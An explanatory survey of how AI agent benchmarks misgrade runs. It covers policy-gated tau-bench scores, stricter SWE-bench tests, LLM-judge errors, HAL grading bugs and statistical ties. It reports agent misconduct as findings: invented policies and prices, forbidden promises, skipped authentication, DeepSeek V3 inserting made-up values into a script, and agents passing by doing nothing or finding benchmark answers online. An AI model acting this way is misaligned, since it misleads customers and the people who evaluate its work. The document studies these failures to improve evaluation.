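A run's gated score is its tau-bench result multiplied by these six values. All seven numbers are 0 or 1, so a single "no" turns a pass into a failure. The judge also checked tone, identity and the handling of personal data, but all three models had perfect scores on those checks, so including them would not have changed the gated scores.

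| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, success rate | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Retail, gated | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Retail, share of successes rejected | 27% | 56% | 76% |
| Airline, success rate | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Airline, gated | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Airline, share of successes rejected | 27% | 38% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral leads Kimi by 7 points in the original success rates but trails by 11 points when successes that break the rules are excluded. About 23.5% of Mistral's successes remain, compared with 44.3% of Kimi's. The ranking reverses because the ratio of these shares, 0.235/0.443 ≈ 0.53, is well below the ratio of Kimi's original success rate to Mistral's, 0.61/0.68 ≈ 0.90. Mistral would have needed to keep about 40% of its successes to tie with Kimi.

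Kimi already led Mistral in the airline domain, and the gate widened its lead from 8 points to 21. The judge rejected almost the same share of Mistral's successes in both domains, so the rule-breaking looks like a stable trait of the model, and it reverses the order only where Mistral starts out ahead.

Gating lowers scores even more when an agent has to succeed on all four attempts. In retail, pass^4 falls from 0.58 to 0.24 for GPT-5, from 0.46 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.31 to 0.04 for Kimi. In airline, the gated values are 0.18 for GPT-5, 0.02 for Mistral and 0.06 for Kimi. When only the best of four attempts counts, Mistral's retail score (pass@4) still falls from 0.84 to 0.36, while Kimi's falls from 0.83 to 0.56.

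### What the agents did wrong

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and sorted the violations by type:

| Share of each model's violations | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 35.1% | 30.4% | 24.2% |
| Policy faithfulness | 29.7% | 47.8% | 26.3% |
| Data faithfulness | 5.4% | 17.4% | 28.4% |
| Execution consistency | 18.9% | 2.2% | 14.7% |
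| Intent or unanswered questions | 10.8% | 2.2% | 6.3% |

GPT-5 most often did something the policy didn't permit, such as offering unauthorized compensation or transferring a customer to a human for no good reason. In one run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the profile, which listed regular membership, but still described the customer as a Gold member in its note to the human taking over the case.

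Kimi mostly misstated the policy, for example by inventing a 48-hour window for free cancellation. It also told one customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m.

Mistral was the most likely to make up figures. It quoted $1,197 to upgrade a family of three, which was the price for one passenger.

Many airline tasks test whether the agent refuses an improper request, so the correct final database is often the original one. An agent can pass such a task by changing nothing, whatever it tells the customer. In one run, Mistral agreed to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow it to cancel and promised a $100 certificate. It passed because the conversation ended before it cancelled the ticket or issued the certificate. Kimi passed another task after opening three of a customer's five bookings, settling on the wrong one and transferring the customer to a human.

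But tau-bench's outcome score does penalize some policy violations. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system for blocking tool calls that a written policy forbids, points out that an ineligible cancellation or a forbidden change leaves tau2-bench's airline database in the wrong state, so the grader already fails those runs. Blocking the forbidden calls raised airline success, and the increase was significant for the probability of succeeding two, three or four times in a row. In retail, success fell slightly, but the drops could be due to chance.

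So the gate mainly catches problems the database doesn't record, such as false statements, missing consent and needless transfers. False statements about policy or data make up 35% of GPT-5's violations in the table, 65% of Kimi's and 55% of Mistral's. These violations are worth scoring because a customer who misses a flight after being told the wrong departure time has a legitimate complaint. They are also harder to grade than a database, so the quality of the judge matters.

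### How solid is the reversal?

GPT-5 judged its own answers as well as those of the other two models. If it is lenient toward its own style of answer, its gated scores are too high. That is a good reason to add a second judge, but it hardly affects the reversal, which is between the other two models. GPT-5 also ranked first in both domains before gating.

The judge might have rejected too many of Mistral's successes. In the manual review, Cao and colleagues confirmed 94% to 95% of the rejections for each model, but all of those cases were airline tasks, and the reversal is in retail. A separate check of 150 randomly chosen assessments confirmed 89%. Even if the judge made no mistakes about Kimi, it would have to be wrong about 21% of the Mistral retail successes it rejected to erase the 11-point gap, which is higher than the error rate in either check.

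Neither check measured how many violations the judge missed. Missed violations could explain the result only if about 41% of Kimi's surviving retail successes contained one and none of Mistral's did. That seems unlikely, but people could check with little effort by reviewing some of the surviving successes.

Some confirmed violations also weren't the agent's fault. The simulated customer sometimes approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, leaving the agent no turn to act. This happened in four of Mistral's 14 execution failures. The review rejected three Mistral cases, but none of these four. The four may also contain other violations. In one GPT-5 run, the agent refused several improper requests and then offered a legitimate new booking, which the customer accepted in the last message. If the agent had made the booking, the benchmark would have failed the run, because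 its database check allowed no changes. A gate that examines only passes can't correct a wrongful failure of this kind.

A more serious weakness is that all violations count equally. One of Kimi's rejected runs told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified but left out the exception for cabin upgrades. It scores 0, the same as the run that took $209 instead of $69. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk. The published figures don't show whether the reversal would persist under a narrower gate. In retail, 50% of Mistral's runs and 73% of Kimi's complied with the policy in their actions. If the gate had only that condition, Mistral would score between 0.18 and 0.50 and Kimi between 0.34 and 0.61, depending on how many compliant runs were also successful.

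Mistral's original 7-point lead over Kimi could well be due to sampling error. If the study used the benchmark's full retail set of about 115 tasks, with four attempts at each, every model has about 460 retail runs. If those runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two models would be about 3 points, and the lead would be slightly more than two standard errors. But repeated attempts at a task tend to succeed or fail together. Mistral's pass^4 of 0.46 is more than double the 0.21 we would expect from independent attempts at equally hard tasks. In the worst case, four attempts give no more information than one, and the standard error is about 6 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between these two figures.

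The gated gap is better supported. By the same reasoning, its standard error is about 3 to 5 points, so the 11-point gap is at least two standard errors. The data support the claim that Kimi has more clean successes than Mistral in retail better than the claim that Mistral has more successes before gating. The gate may have separated two models that were nearly tied, which is useful but less dramatic than overturning a ranking.

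It is also one reversal out of six comparisons, since three models make three pairs in each of two domains.

### Which rules should count?

The result of any gate depends on which rules it checks. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract every explicit rule from the agent's system prompt and tool descriptions, and then uses a model to judge each run against those rules. For one airline run, it extracted 68 rules about the agent's responses and 36 about the order of its steps.

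AgentPex evaluated 424 tau2-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Of Claude's 58 runs with a perfect reward, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. Counting only perfect-reward runs without violations would leave Claude with 10 successes in 140 runs.

This result is less damning than it sounds because most of the violations did the customer no obvious harm. The most common, with 449 of 723 instances, was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid. Claude did this in 128 of its 140 runs. In another run, Claude correctly canceled two duplicate bookings but lost points for remarking that the itinerary now made more sense, because the agent isn't supposed to make subjective comments.

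o4-mini never mixed text with a tool call, but it was the only one of the three models to skip required authentication. Seven times, it changed accounts without verifying the customer's identity. Most companies would much rather have extra text than skipped authentication. A gate that treats every rule alike would penalize Claude in nearly every run for formatting, and o4-mini only occasionally for a security failure.

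AgentPex itself uses a softer score from 0 to 100. It takes a weighted average of seven evaluations and caps it at the lowest score on any critical one. This score also reverses the order:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a perfect reward | 41.4% | 38.6% | 37.5% |
| AgentPex score | 57.6 | 62.9 | 62.6 |

Claude goes from first to last, but the comparison is weak.

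Because Sharma and colleagues selected the runs so that about 35% would be successes, the reward row partly reflects their selection. An agent can also lose points twice for one mistake, because the extracting model may list the same rule under two headings. The researchers' example is the ban on mixing text with tool calls, the rule that Claude broke most.

### Web agents and completion under policy

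Web agents offer a test outside customer service. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, attached 3,057 policies to 375 tasks in business software, such as asking for confirmation before deleting a record. Their measure, Completion under Policy, counts a task only if the agent finishes it without a single violation. They tested three agents, all built on GPT-4o, so the comparison is between scaffolds:

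| Agent | Completion | Completion under Policy | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | about 34% | 20% | 59% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |

When completions that violate policies don't count, the agents' average completion rate falls from 24.3% to 15.0%, but their ranking stays the same. The top two agents lose nearly equal shares of their completions, so their order doesn't change. WebVoyager loses a much smaller share but starts too far behind to catch up. Levy and colleagues think it loses less because it seldom got far enough into a task for the policies to apply, not because it behaved better.

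Completion under Policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active policy to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while plain completion barely changed. A gated score therefore depends on how many rules the benchmark's designers wrote, and gated scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable. The checks can also be crude. To decide whether an agent asked for consent, the grader compares its message with a template, so an agent that asks in its own words may fail.

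### Violations in HAL's logs

Kapoor and colleagues looked for misconduct across a wider range of tasks, using an automated tool called Docent to search the logs of 1,634 runs from three of HAL's benchmarks. It flagged instruction violations in 45% of successful runs on AssistantBench, where agents research questions on the web, and 28% on CORE-Bench, where they reproduce the results of scientific papers. It flagged none on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems.

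These percentages measure different faults. On AssistantBench, a violation meant giving an answer without finding the evidence for all of it, such as saying a bar had wheelchair access without checking. On CORE-Bench, it meant using the wrong field names or data types in the final report. A gate would reject both, but only the unsupported answer is close to a corrupt success.

The shortcuts are more troubling. Some CORE-Bench agents guessed a result or read it from the source code instead of running the code as required, and DeepSeek V3 edited a script to insert made-up values. On AssistantBench, Kapoor and colleagues report eight cases where an agent found the benchmark's answers online, but in two of the three examples they describe, the agent continued without using them.

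They also found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. These examples come from a tau-bench scaffold that they later excluded because its prompts contained test tasks. Booking on the wrong card should also leave the database in the wrong state, so the run should fail anyway. These runs are therefore weak evidence that the benchmark rewards misconduct.

Kapoor and colleagues report violation rates by benchmark rather than by model, so we can't tell from them whether a gate would change HAL's rankings. They have published the logs, so anyone willing to pay for the judging could work out the rates for each model.

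## Correcting wrong verdicts from tests, judges and grading code

If tau-bench's grader works properly, an agent that books a flight on the wrong credit card fails because the final database is wrong, and no extra rule is needed. Researchers who trust outcome scores think every benchmark should work this way. They think agents should be ranked by outcomes, and that a ranking usually goes wrong because the benchmark recorded some outcomes incorrectly. They would correct those verdicts and keep the pass rate.

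A verdict can be wrong because the tests miss a bug, a judge or an answer key mislabels the run, or the code around the grader malfunctions and scores a run that was never graded.

### Tests that pass wrong patches

One SWE-bench task comes from seaborn, a Python charting library. Seaborn's PolyFit function fits a curve to points with x and y values, and the task is to make it handle missing data. The hidden test uses data with gaps in both x and y. An IBM agent wrote a patch that drops missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists differ in length. The patch passes the test but fails whenever a value is missing from x alone.

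*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool for finding patches like this. GPT-4o reads the issue, the code and the original tests, chooses where new tests belong, and writes them. The tool then runs the new tests on two copies of the project, one with the human developers' fix and one with the agent's. If the results differ, two of the researchers read the patch and decide whether the original tests were too weak. For seaborn, the new test uses data with gaps only in x.

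They also found a bug in SWE-bench itself. The benchmark extracts test results from the log of each test run, but it did this incorrectly when a test's entry ran over two lines. For one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Fixing the bug changed the reference data for 54% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and exposed 79 wrong patches there, while the new tests exposed 92. Counting patches found both ways only once, the total was 169 wrong passes on Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite.

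ddkang, in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, describes the effect as "significant ranking changes" for 41% of agents on Lite and 24% on Verified. The figures are right (18 of 44 agents and 11 of 45), but most of the moves are tiny. On Verified, Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three, so first and second place became a tie at 53.6%. Many of the other changes also come from making or breaking ties. Counting only pairs where one agent was strictly ahead before the correction and strictly behind after it, the published tables show 2 reversals among 990 pairs on Verified and 8 among 946 on Lite. One of the two on Verified is between systems that solve about 1% of the tasks.

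### A harsher set of tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), also led by Boxi Yu, searched much more thoroughly. GPT-5 first writes extra tests and loosens any that require incidental details, such as the exact wording of an error message. The tool then traces which lines of code depend on the change, and GPT-5 adds tests for any of those lines that no test has run yet.

In the next stage, GPT-5 looks for gaps in the tests by writing wrong patches that pass the original ones. One task from astropy, an astronomy library, requires a file reader to recognize "NO" as missing data in any mix of upper and lower case. GPT-5 wrote a patch that accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed the existing tests. Three language models vote on whether such a patch is really wrong. If it is and it still passes the strengthened tests, GPT-5 writes a test that catches it. If a correct patch fails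 because its code looks different from the developers' fix, GPT-5 loosens the test.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, or 19.8%. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. The average score fell by 14.6 points, and the order changed a good deal:

| Agent | Original score | New score | Passes rejected | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
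| TRAE + Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 21.1% | 1 → 5 |
| live-SWE-agent + Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 15.5% | 2 → 1 |
| TRAE (June 2025) | 75.2% | 58.0% | 22.9% | 7 → 18 |
| Sonar + Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 64.2% | 14.4% | 8 → 2 |
| OpenHands + GPT-5 | 71.8% | 61.2% | 14.8% | 20 → 11 |

The top two agents swapped places, as the first section's rule for reversals implies. TRAE originally scored higher, but it kept only 78.9% of its passes while live-SWE-agent kept 84.5%. The ratio of those shares, 0.93, is further from 1 than the ratio of their original scores, 0.98. By the published ranks, 77 of the 435 pairs among the 30 agents changed order, for a Kendall's tau of about 0.65.

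So many pairs changed order because the agents' original scores spanned only 8.4 points, while the deductions ranged from 10.6 to 18.4 points. In a separate ranking of 29 models that all use one minimal scaffold, the same tests change the order of only 10 of 406 pairs, for a tau of 0.95. Those models range from 8.0% to 74.4%, and most gaps are too wide for the deductions to close. The shared scaffold probably doesn't explain the stability, since the deductions still vary from 12.8 to 19.0 points among models that started above 50%. Weak tests therefore matter most to someone choosing among the top scorers.

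The problem persists on a harder benchmark. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent had scored only 45.9%, the new tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points.

### Are the stricter verdicts right?

Some of the rejected patches are less clearly wrong than the seaborn one. In one Django task, the PostgreSQL client has to pass the password through an environment variable. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches don't, so they fail if the password is stored as a number. That is a real bug, but there is no mention of numeric passwords in Yu, Cao and colleagues' summary of the request, and some maintainers would accept the patch. Stricter tests can gradually raise the standard for a correct patch as well as enforce the existing one.

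Tests derived from the developers' fix can also reject other good fixes. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 had tests tied too closely to the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before producing the results above. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683 and the average drop from 14.6 points to 11.2. They also examined 100 rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. These checks are useful, but they were done by the people who built the tests, and independent developers might have accepted more of the patches.

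The new order at the top could hold despite a fair number of wrong rejections. The stricter tests put live-SWE-agent 16 tasks ahead of TRAE. Even if every rejection of live-SWE-agent was right, at least 16 of TRAE's 83 rejections (19%) would have to be wrong to erase that lead. The tests also don't seem to favor agents built on GPT-5, which wrote the tests. OpenHands with GPT-5 lost the fewest points of the 30, but two Prometheus agents with GPT-5 lost 15.2 and 16.0 points, both more than the average.

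A bigger limitation is that both tools re-examine only passes. OpenAI found SWE-bench tests that reject valid fixes, and stricter tests can't restore credit to the agents that wrote those fixes. The lost credit may be large. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) cites an automated audit that found problems in over a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Removing the flawed tasks changed the rankings and raised average scores by 9.9%. Even after correcting both false passes and false failures, the score gaps between neighboring agents might be too small to rank them.

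### An audit of ten benchmarks

SWE-bench is not unusually careless. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Its 43 items cover how a benchmark reports its results and two kinds of validity:

- **Outcome validity:** the grader passes a run if and only if the agent did the task.
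- **Task validity:** an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity. None met every item on reporting. Some of the faults were large:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| tau-bench, airline | Some tasks require leaving the database alone, so doing nothing passes | An agent that returns empty replies scores 38% |
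| SWE-Lancer (freelance coding) | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | Loose text matching and an unchecked LLM judge | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

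In one WebArena task, an agent gave the length of a route as "45 + 8 minutes". WebArena marked that answer correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes.

These figures show how wrong a score is or could be, not how wrong a ranking is. The loophole in SWE-Lancer has no effect if no agent exploits it. The fault in tau-bench is more worrying because it favors agents that often give up. The empty-reply agent scored 38% and so ranked above an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

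### Experts, rules and LLM judges

Tests give a definite result for code, but web agents are harder to grade because they may answer in free text or reach the right page by an unexpected route. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts review 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks. For each run, an expert judged whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused unwanted side effects and whether it repeated actions needlessly. A second annotator relabeled GPT-4o's runs on WebArena and agreed on success 89.3% of the time.

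They then compared the experts' labels with two cheaper kinds of grader. The benchmarks' own rules were strict, passing only 55.9% of the runs that the experts counted as successes. When the rules did pass a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. One question asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and failed because the rule required the name alone.

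LLM judges were more lenient. None of the 12 reached 70% precision, meaning experts considered more than 30% of the runs each judge passed to be failures. A common problem was that the judge accepted the agent's own account. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart but never bought it, yet the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

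Huang used the same data to see which agent each grader would choose. The experts ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first with a success rate of 33.9%, ahead of GPT-4o with 32.8%. A judge based on GPT-4o-mini ranked GPT-4o first. On average, that judge overstated success by 7.9 points and the rule-based grader understated it by 8.6. These averages don't explain the change in ranking, because the same error in every agent's score would not change the order.

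To see what does explain it, let p be an agent's true success rate, FN the share of its successes that the grader fails, and FP the share of its failures that the grader passes. The measured rate is

p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP

If the false-negative rate (FN) and false-positive rate (FP) are the same for two agents, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by (1 − FN − FP). Huang puts the GPT-4o-mini judge's FP at 0.18, and Lù and colleagues found that one version of this judge missed about 14% of true successes. At those rates, Claude's lead of 1.1 points would shrink to about 0.75 points.

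A small difference in how the judge treats the two agents can reverse their ranking. About two-thirds of each agent's runs failed, so each extra percentage point in the judge's false-positive rate adds about 0.67 points to the agent's measured score. If the judge wrongly passed 19% of GPT-4o's failed runs and 17.5% of Claude's, GPT-4o would rank higher.

This switch is weak evidence of a bad judge, though. Each agent had 351 runs, so the experts' 1.1-point lead for Claude amounts to four runs. Different experts would probably disagree on more than four labels.

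A stronger case is hidden in the results for the other models. Lù and colleagues published separate scores for three of the benchmarks, VisualWebArena, WebArena and WorkArena++. Converting those percentages back into runs gives the following totals out of about 257 runs per agent. (Llama 3.3 is missing because it can't process images and didn't attempt VisualWebArena.)

| Agent | Successes according to experts | According to a GPT-4o judge | According to the rules |
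|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85 | 100 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 93 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 58 | 86 | 49 |

The experts put GPT-4o 24 runs ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, and the rules put it 9 runs behind. The rules undercounted GPT-4o by 42 runs and Qwen by only 9. Strict text matching could cause this difference if one agent tends to answer in sentences and another gives only the answer, but the published results don't show whether that is the reason here.

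The GPT-4o judge erred in the opposite direction, overcounting Qwen by 28 runs, Claude by 15 and GPT-4o by 11. This didn't change the overall order, but on WebArena alone it put Qwen ahead of GPT-4o. The extra credit for Qwen is consistent with the judge's tendency to accept the agent's claims. In one example from Lù and colleagues, Qwen opened the second product in the first row of a page and stated that it was in the second row, and the judge passed the run. The table shows no sign that the judge favored its own model.

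One possible repair is to calibrate the automatic grader against a sample of expert labels. Huang fitted a model that predicts the expert's label from the grader's verdict and the benchmark the run came from. After correction, the average was 27.8% for the judge and 27.9% for the rules, against 27.8% for the experts. This method corrects the overall level of the scores but can do little for the ranking of agents. The correction doesn't depend on which agent produced the run, so two agents on the same benchmark stay in essentially the order the grader gave them. Correcting the ranking requires enough expert labels for each agent to measure the grader's errors on that agent's runs, and a new agent may need new labels.

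Answer keys written by people can also be wrong. BIRD, one of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues audited, tests whether a system can turn questions into database queries. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the labels in BIRD's development set contain errors. At that error rate, the ranking on that set can't reliably separate the top system from the next 20.

### Episodes that nobody graded

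A benchmark with a sound grader can still report wrong scores if the grader doesn't run. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found this problem in HAL, even though its developers have worked hard to make agent evaluation rigorous.

HAL ran nine models on tau-bench's airline tasks with both the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling scaffold and its own general-purpose scaffold, the Generalist. On the 41 tasks whose solution involves looking up or changing something in the database, the Generalist passed 30% of the time, 13 points below Tool-Calling. A reader could reasonably conclude that a general-purpose agent does much worse than a specialized one on specialized work.

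The real cause was how the Generalist ends a conversation. tau-bench compares the databases only when an episode formally ends, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist finishes its work, sends a closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't answer that message with the stop signal, so the grader doesn't run and HAL stores a score of 0. The grader ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

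Liu graded the missing episodes without running any agent again. He took each agent's tool calls from the logs, replayed them in the same version of the environment and applied the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's pass rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the 13-point gap became a tie:

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
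| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The two scaffolds tie only on average, because the Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points, and makes up the difference with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini is the only model with which the two scaffolds change order.

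Comparisons between individual runs changed more. Grading every episode reversed 48 of the 351 pairs among the 27 runs. The missing grades had lowered some models' scores far more than others'. With the Generalist, o4-mini gained 20 points and GPT-4.1 gained 7, so o4-mini went from 2 points behind GPT-4.1 to 11 points ahead. But a single run covers only about 41 tasks, so one task is worth more than 2 points, and many of the 48 reversals may be between runs that were never clearly different. Liu bases his argument on the direction of the change, which favored the Generalist with every model.

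The corrected pass rate of 43% probably overstates how often the Generalist really helped the customer. Most of the improvement comes from tasks where the agent only has to look something up, and tau-bench passes those if the database is unchanged. The same loophole let Zhu and colleagues' empty-reply agent score 38%. Applying the rule to both scaffolds is fair, because Tool-Calling already benefited from it. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's pass rate rose only from 28% to 33%. That gain is solid, because the agent's own actions include the required change in all 23 of these newly passed episodes.

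Other problems remain after the correction. HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 tasks, and HAL now offers a cleaner set of 26. The two scaffolds also have different step limits, and the Generalist must open a file to read the airline's policy, while Tool-Calling gets it in its instructions. The corrected scores compare the scaffolds as HAL built them, which is still better than comparing them with half the episodes ungraded.

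### Doubled costs and actions the agent never took

HAL also misreports what many runs cost. Its logging software recorded many model calls twice, once for an outer wrapper and once for the request inside it, and HAL added up both. Liu found the reported usage was exactly double the true figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. The leaderboard lists one Tool-Calling run with Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, but it cost $74.99.

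Because only some costs are doubled, an agent that costs $50 can be listed at $100 and look more expensive than one that costs $75. Someone looking for the cheapest agent at a given accuracy could easily choose the wrong one. On SciCode, all ten runs with the simplest scaffold have correct costs, while most runs with the other two scaffolds are listed at about twice their true cost.

The third fault on HAL is that some trajectories include the grader's actions as well as the agent's. To work out the correct final database, tau-bench's grader carries out the correct actions in the same environment the agent used. The environment adds them to its list of actions, and HAL saved the whole list as the agent's. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record shows the complete correct solution.

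The extra recorded actions didn't change any pass rates, but they could badly mislead someone who used the records to score an agent's process. A method that rewards similarity to a reference solution would credit an agent that did nothing with a perfect sequence of steps. Removing the extra actions isn't simple, because they are usually at the end of the record but are in the middle if the Generalist transferred the customer to a human. Liu's first audit missed 73 episodes for this reason, and he published a correction.

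### Regrading old runs

When a benchmark's developers improve the grader, they can apply the new version to saved runs to keep old and new scores comparable, but regrading can introduce new errors. Even an unchanged grader can be inconsistent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that 16 recorded passes on Terminal-Bench failed when the grader ran again on the saved output, while no recorded failure became a pass.

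Liu regraded saved tau2-bench runs with several versions of the benchmark's software and got very different results in three of its domains:

- **Banking:** The developers announced that a new release would change scores and published tables from before and after. The fixes turned some failures into passes and, in the runs Liu checked, no passes into failures. They still reversed 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth to a tie for fifth.
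- **Airline:** A release changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks. The developers listed the changes but didn't warn that old and new scores were no longer comparable. Regrading four older files changed 77 of 800 verdicts, some in each direction, and reversed the order of GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- **Telecom:** Some agents work in a solo mode, where they operate the customer's phone themselves. The regrading command recognizes this mode by looking for one particular agent name. Four files used a slightly different name, so the software rebuilt the environment without the phone's tools, and every attempt to use them failed. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. The command printed warnings about individual calls and then reported the score as if nothing were wrong.

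The banking change is a full correction because the new grader is better and the developers told people about it. The airline change alters what counts as success, so the old and new scores can both be right by their own criteria. The telecom result comes from a bug. A reader who saw only the new scores could not tell which of these had happened, so Liu proposes labeling every score with the grader version that produced it and listing the changed verdicts with every regrade.

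He also proposes that leaderboards publish the share of episodes that the grader scored. That figure alone would have exposed the problem with the Generalist, and publishing it takes almost no extra work because HAL already had the data.

Liu reported the three HAL faults on September 3, 2026. By October 7, HAL's maintainers had reproduced all of them and added warnings to the site. The Generalist's airline scores now carry a note that they are a lower bound and not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. The response was quick and honest, but the original scores, costs and records are still in place, and people who already downloaded the data won't see the warnings. As of November 3, the maintainers of tau-bench and tau2-bench had not replied to Liu's reports, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom bug was still waiting for approval.

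## Treating close ranks as ties

Better grading can restore the right order only if the agents differ measurably. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged*, the top two entries on SWE-bench Verified each solve 396 of the 500 tasks, and six more are within 14 tasks of them. If those eight agents are about equally good, almost any change to the tests will reorder them, and the new order will be no more meaningful than the old one. Several researchers think this explains most ranking disagreements among agents with close scores, and they would rather publish ties.

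### How large a gap has to be

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that the gap between two systems on a fixed set of tasks is a fact. Nobody needs a statistical test to know that an agent that solved 396 of 500 tasks solved more than one that solved 394. The test matters when someone takes the gap as evidence about other tasks, as anyone choosing an agent does. The test treats the 500 tasks as a sample from a larger set of similar tasks.

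Since both agents attempted the same tasks, only the tasks that one solved and the other didn't can tell them apart. If the agents are equally good, each of those tasks is as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. Let b be the number that only the first agent solved and c the number that only the second solved. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level if, roughly,

|b − c| > 1.96 × √(b + c)

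*Coding Agents Have Converged* applies an exact version of this test to neighbors in the top 30. Two typical neighbors get different results on 61 tasks, so one would need to lead by about 15 tasks, or 3 percentage points, for the difference to be significant, but the typical lead is one task. None of the 29 neighboring pairs differs significantly, and the smallest p-value is 0.545. On the full SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighboring pairs differ significantly under the same test.

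The leaders are hard to separate because they mostly solve the same tasks. The top ten all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail another 51, which leaves 164 that can distinguish any of them. Dropping the uninformative tasks doesn't help, because the paired test already ignores tasks on which two agents agree. Rescoring the top 30 on the 209 tasks that divide the top 20 more than doubles the spread of scores, from 8.8 to 18.7 points, and swaps three neighboring pairs, but still separates none of them.

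When Terminal-Bench's developers released version 4.0, they removed two tasks that all the latest models solved in five out of five attempts. Removing them saves money but won't separate the leading models. Adding tasks eventually would, but at the current rate of disagreement, it would take about 26,000 tasks to separate a typical pair of adjacent models near the top of SWE-bench Verified.

### From ranks to tiers

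Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, replace ranks with tiers. They work down the list from the top agent, adding each agent to the current tier unless it is significantly worse than that tier's leader. If it is, they start a new tier with it.

Ten agents make 45 pairs, so testing each pair separately at the 5% level would produce some false splits. The leader's score also probably includes some luck, because the leader is chosen for having the best observed score. To account for both problems, Dong and colleagues shuffle the agents' names within each task, which preserves the task's difficulty but removes any link between name and performance. They record the largest difference between any two shuffled agents, relative to its standard error, and repeat the shuffle many times. The largest difference in the actual data counts only if it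 exceeds 95% of these shuffled maximums. They then test the remaining pairs the same way. In simulations with ten equally good agents, this method produced a false split 3% to 6% of the time, compared with 11% to 24% for a simpler correction.

On both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, the top ten form one tier, and none of the 45 pairs on either leaderboard differs significantly. On OSWorld-Verified, where agents operate a desktop computer, the seven top-ten agents with task-level data form two tiers, but no two agents next to each other in the ranking differ significantly.

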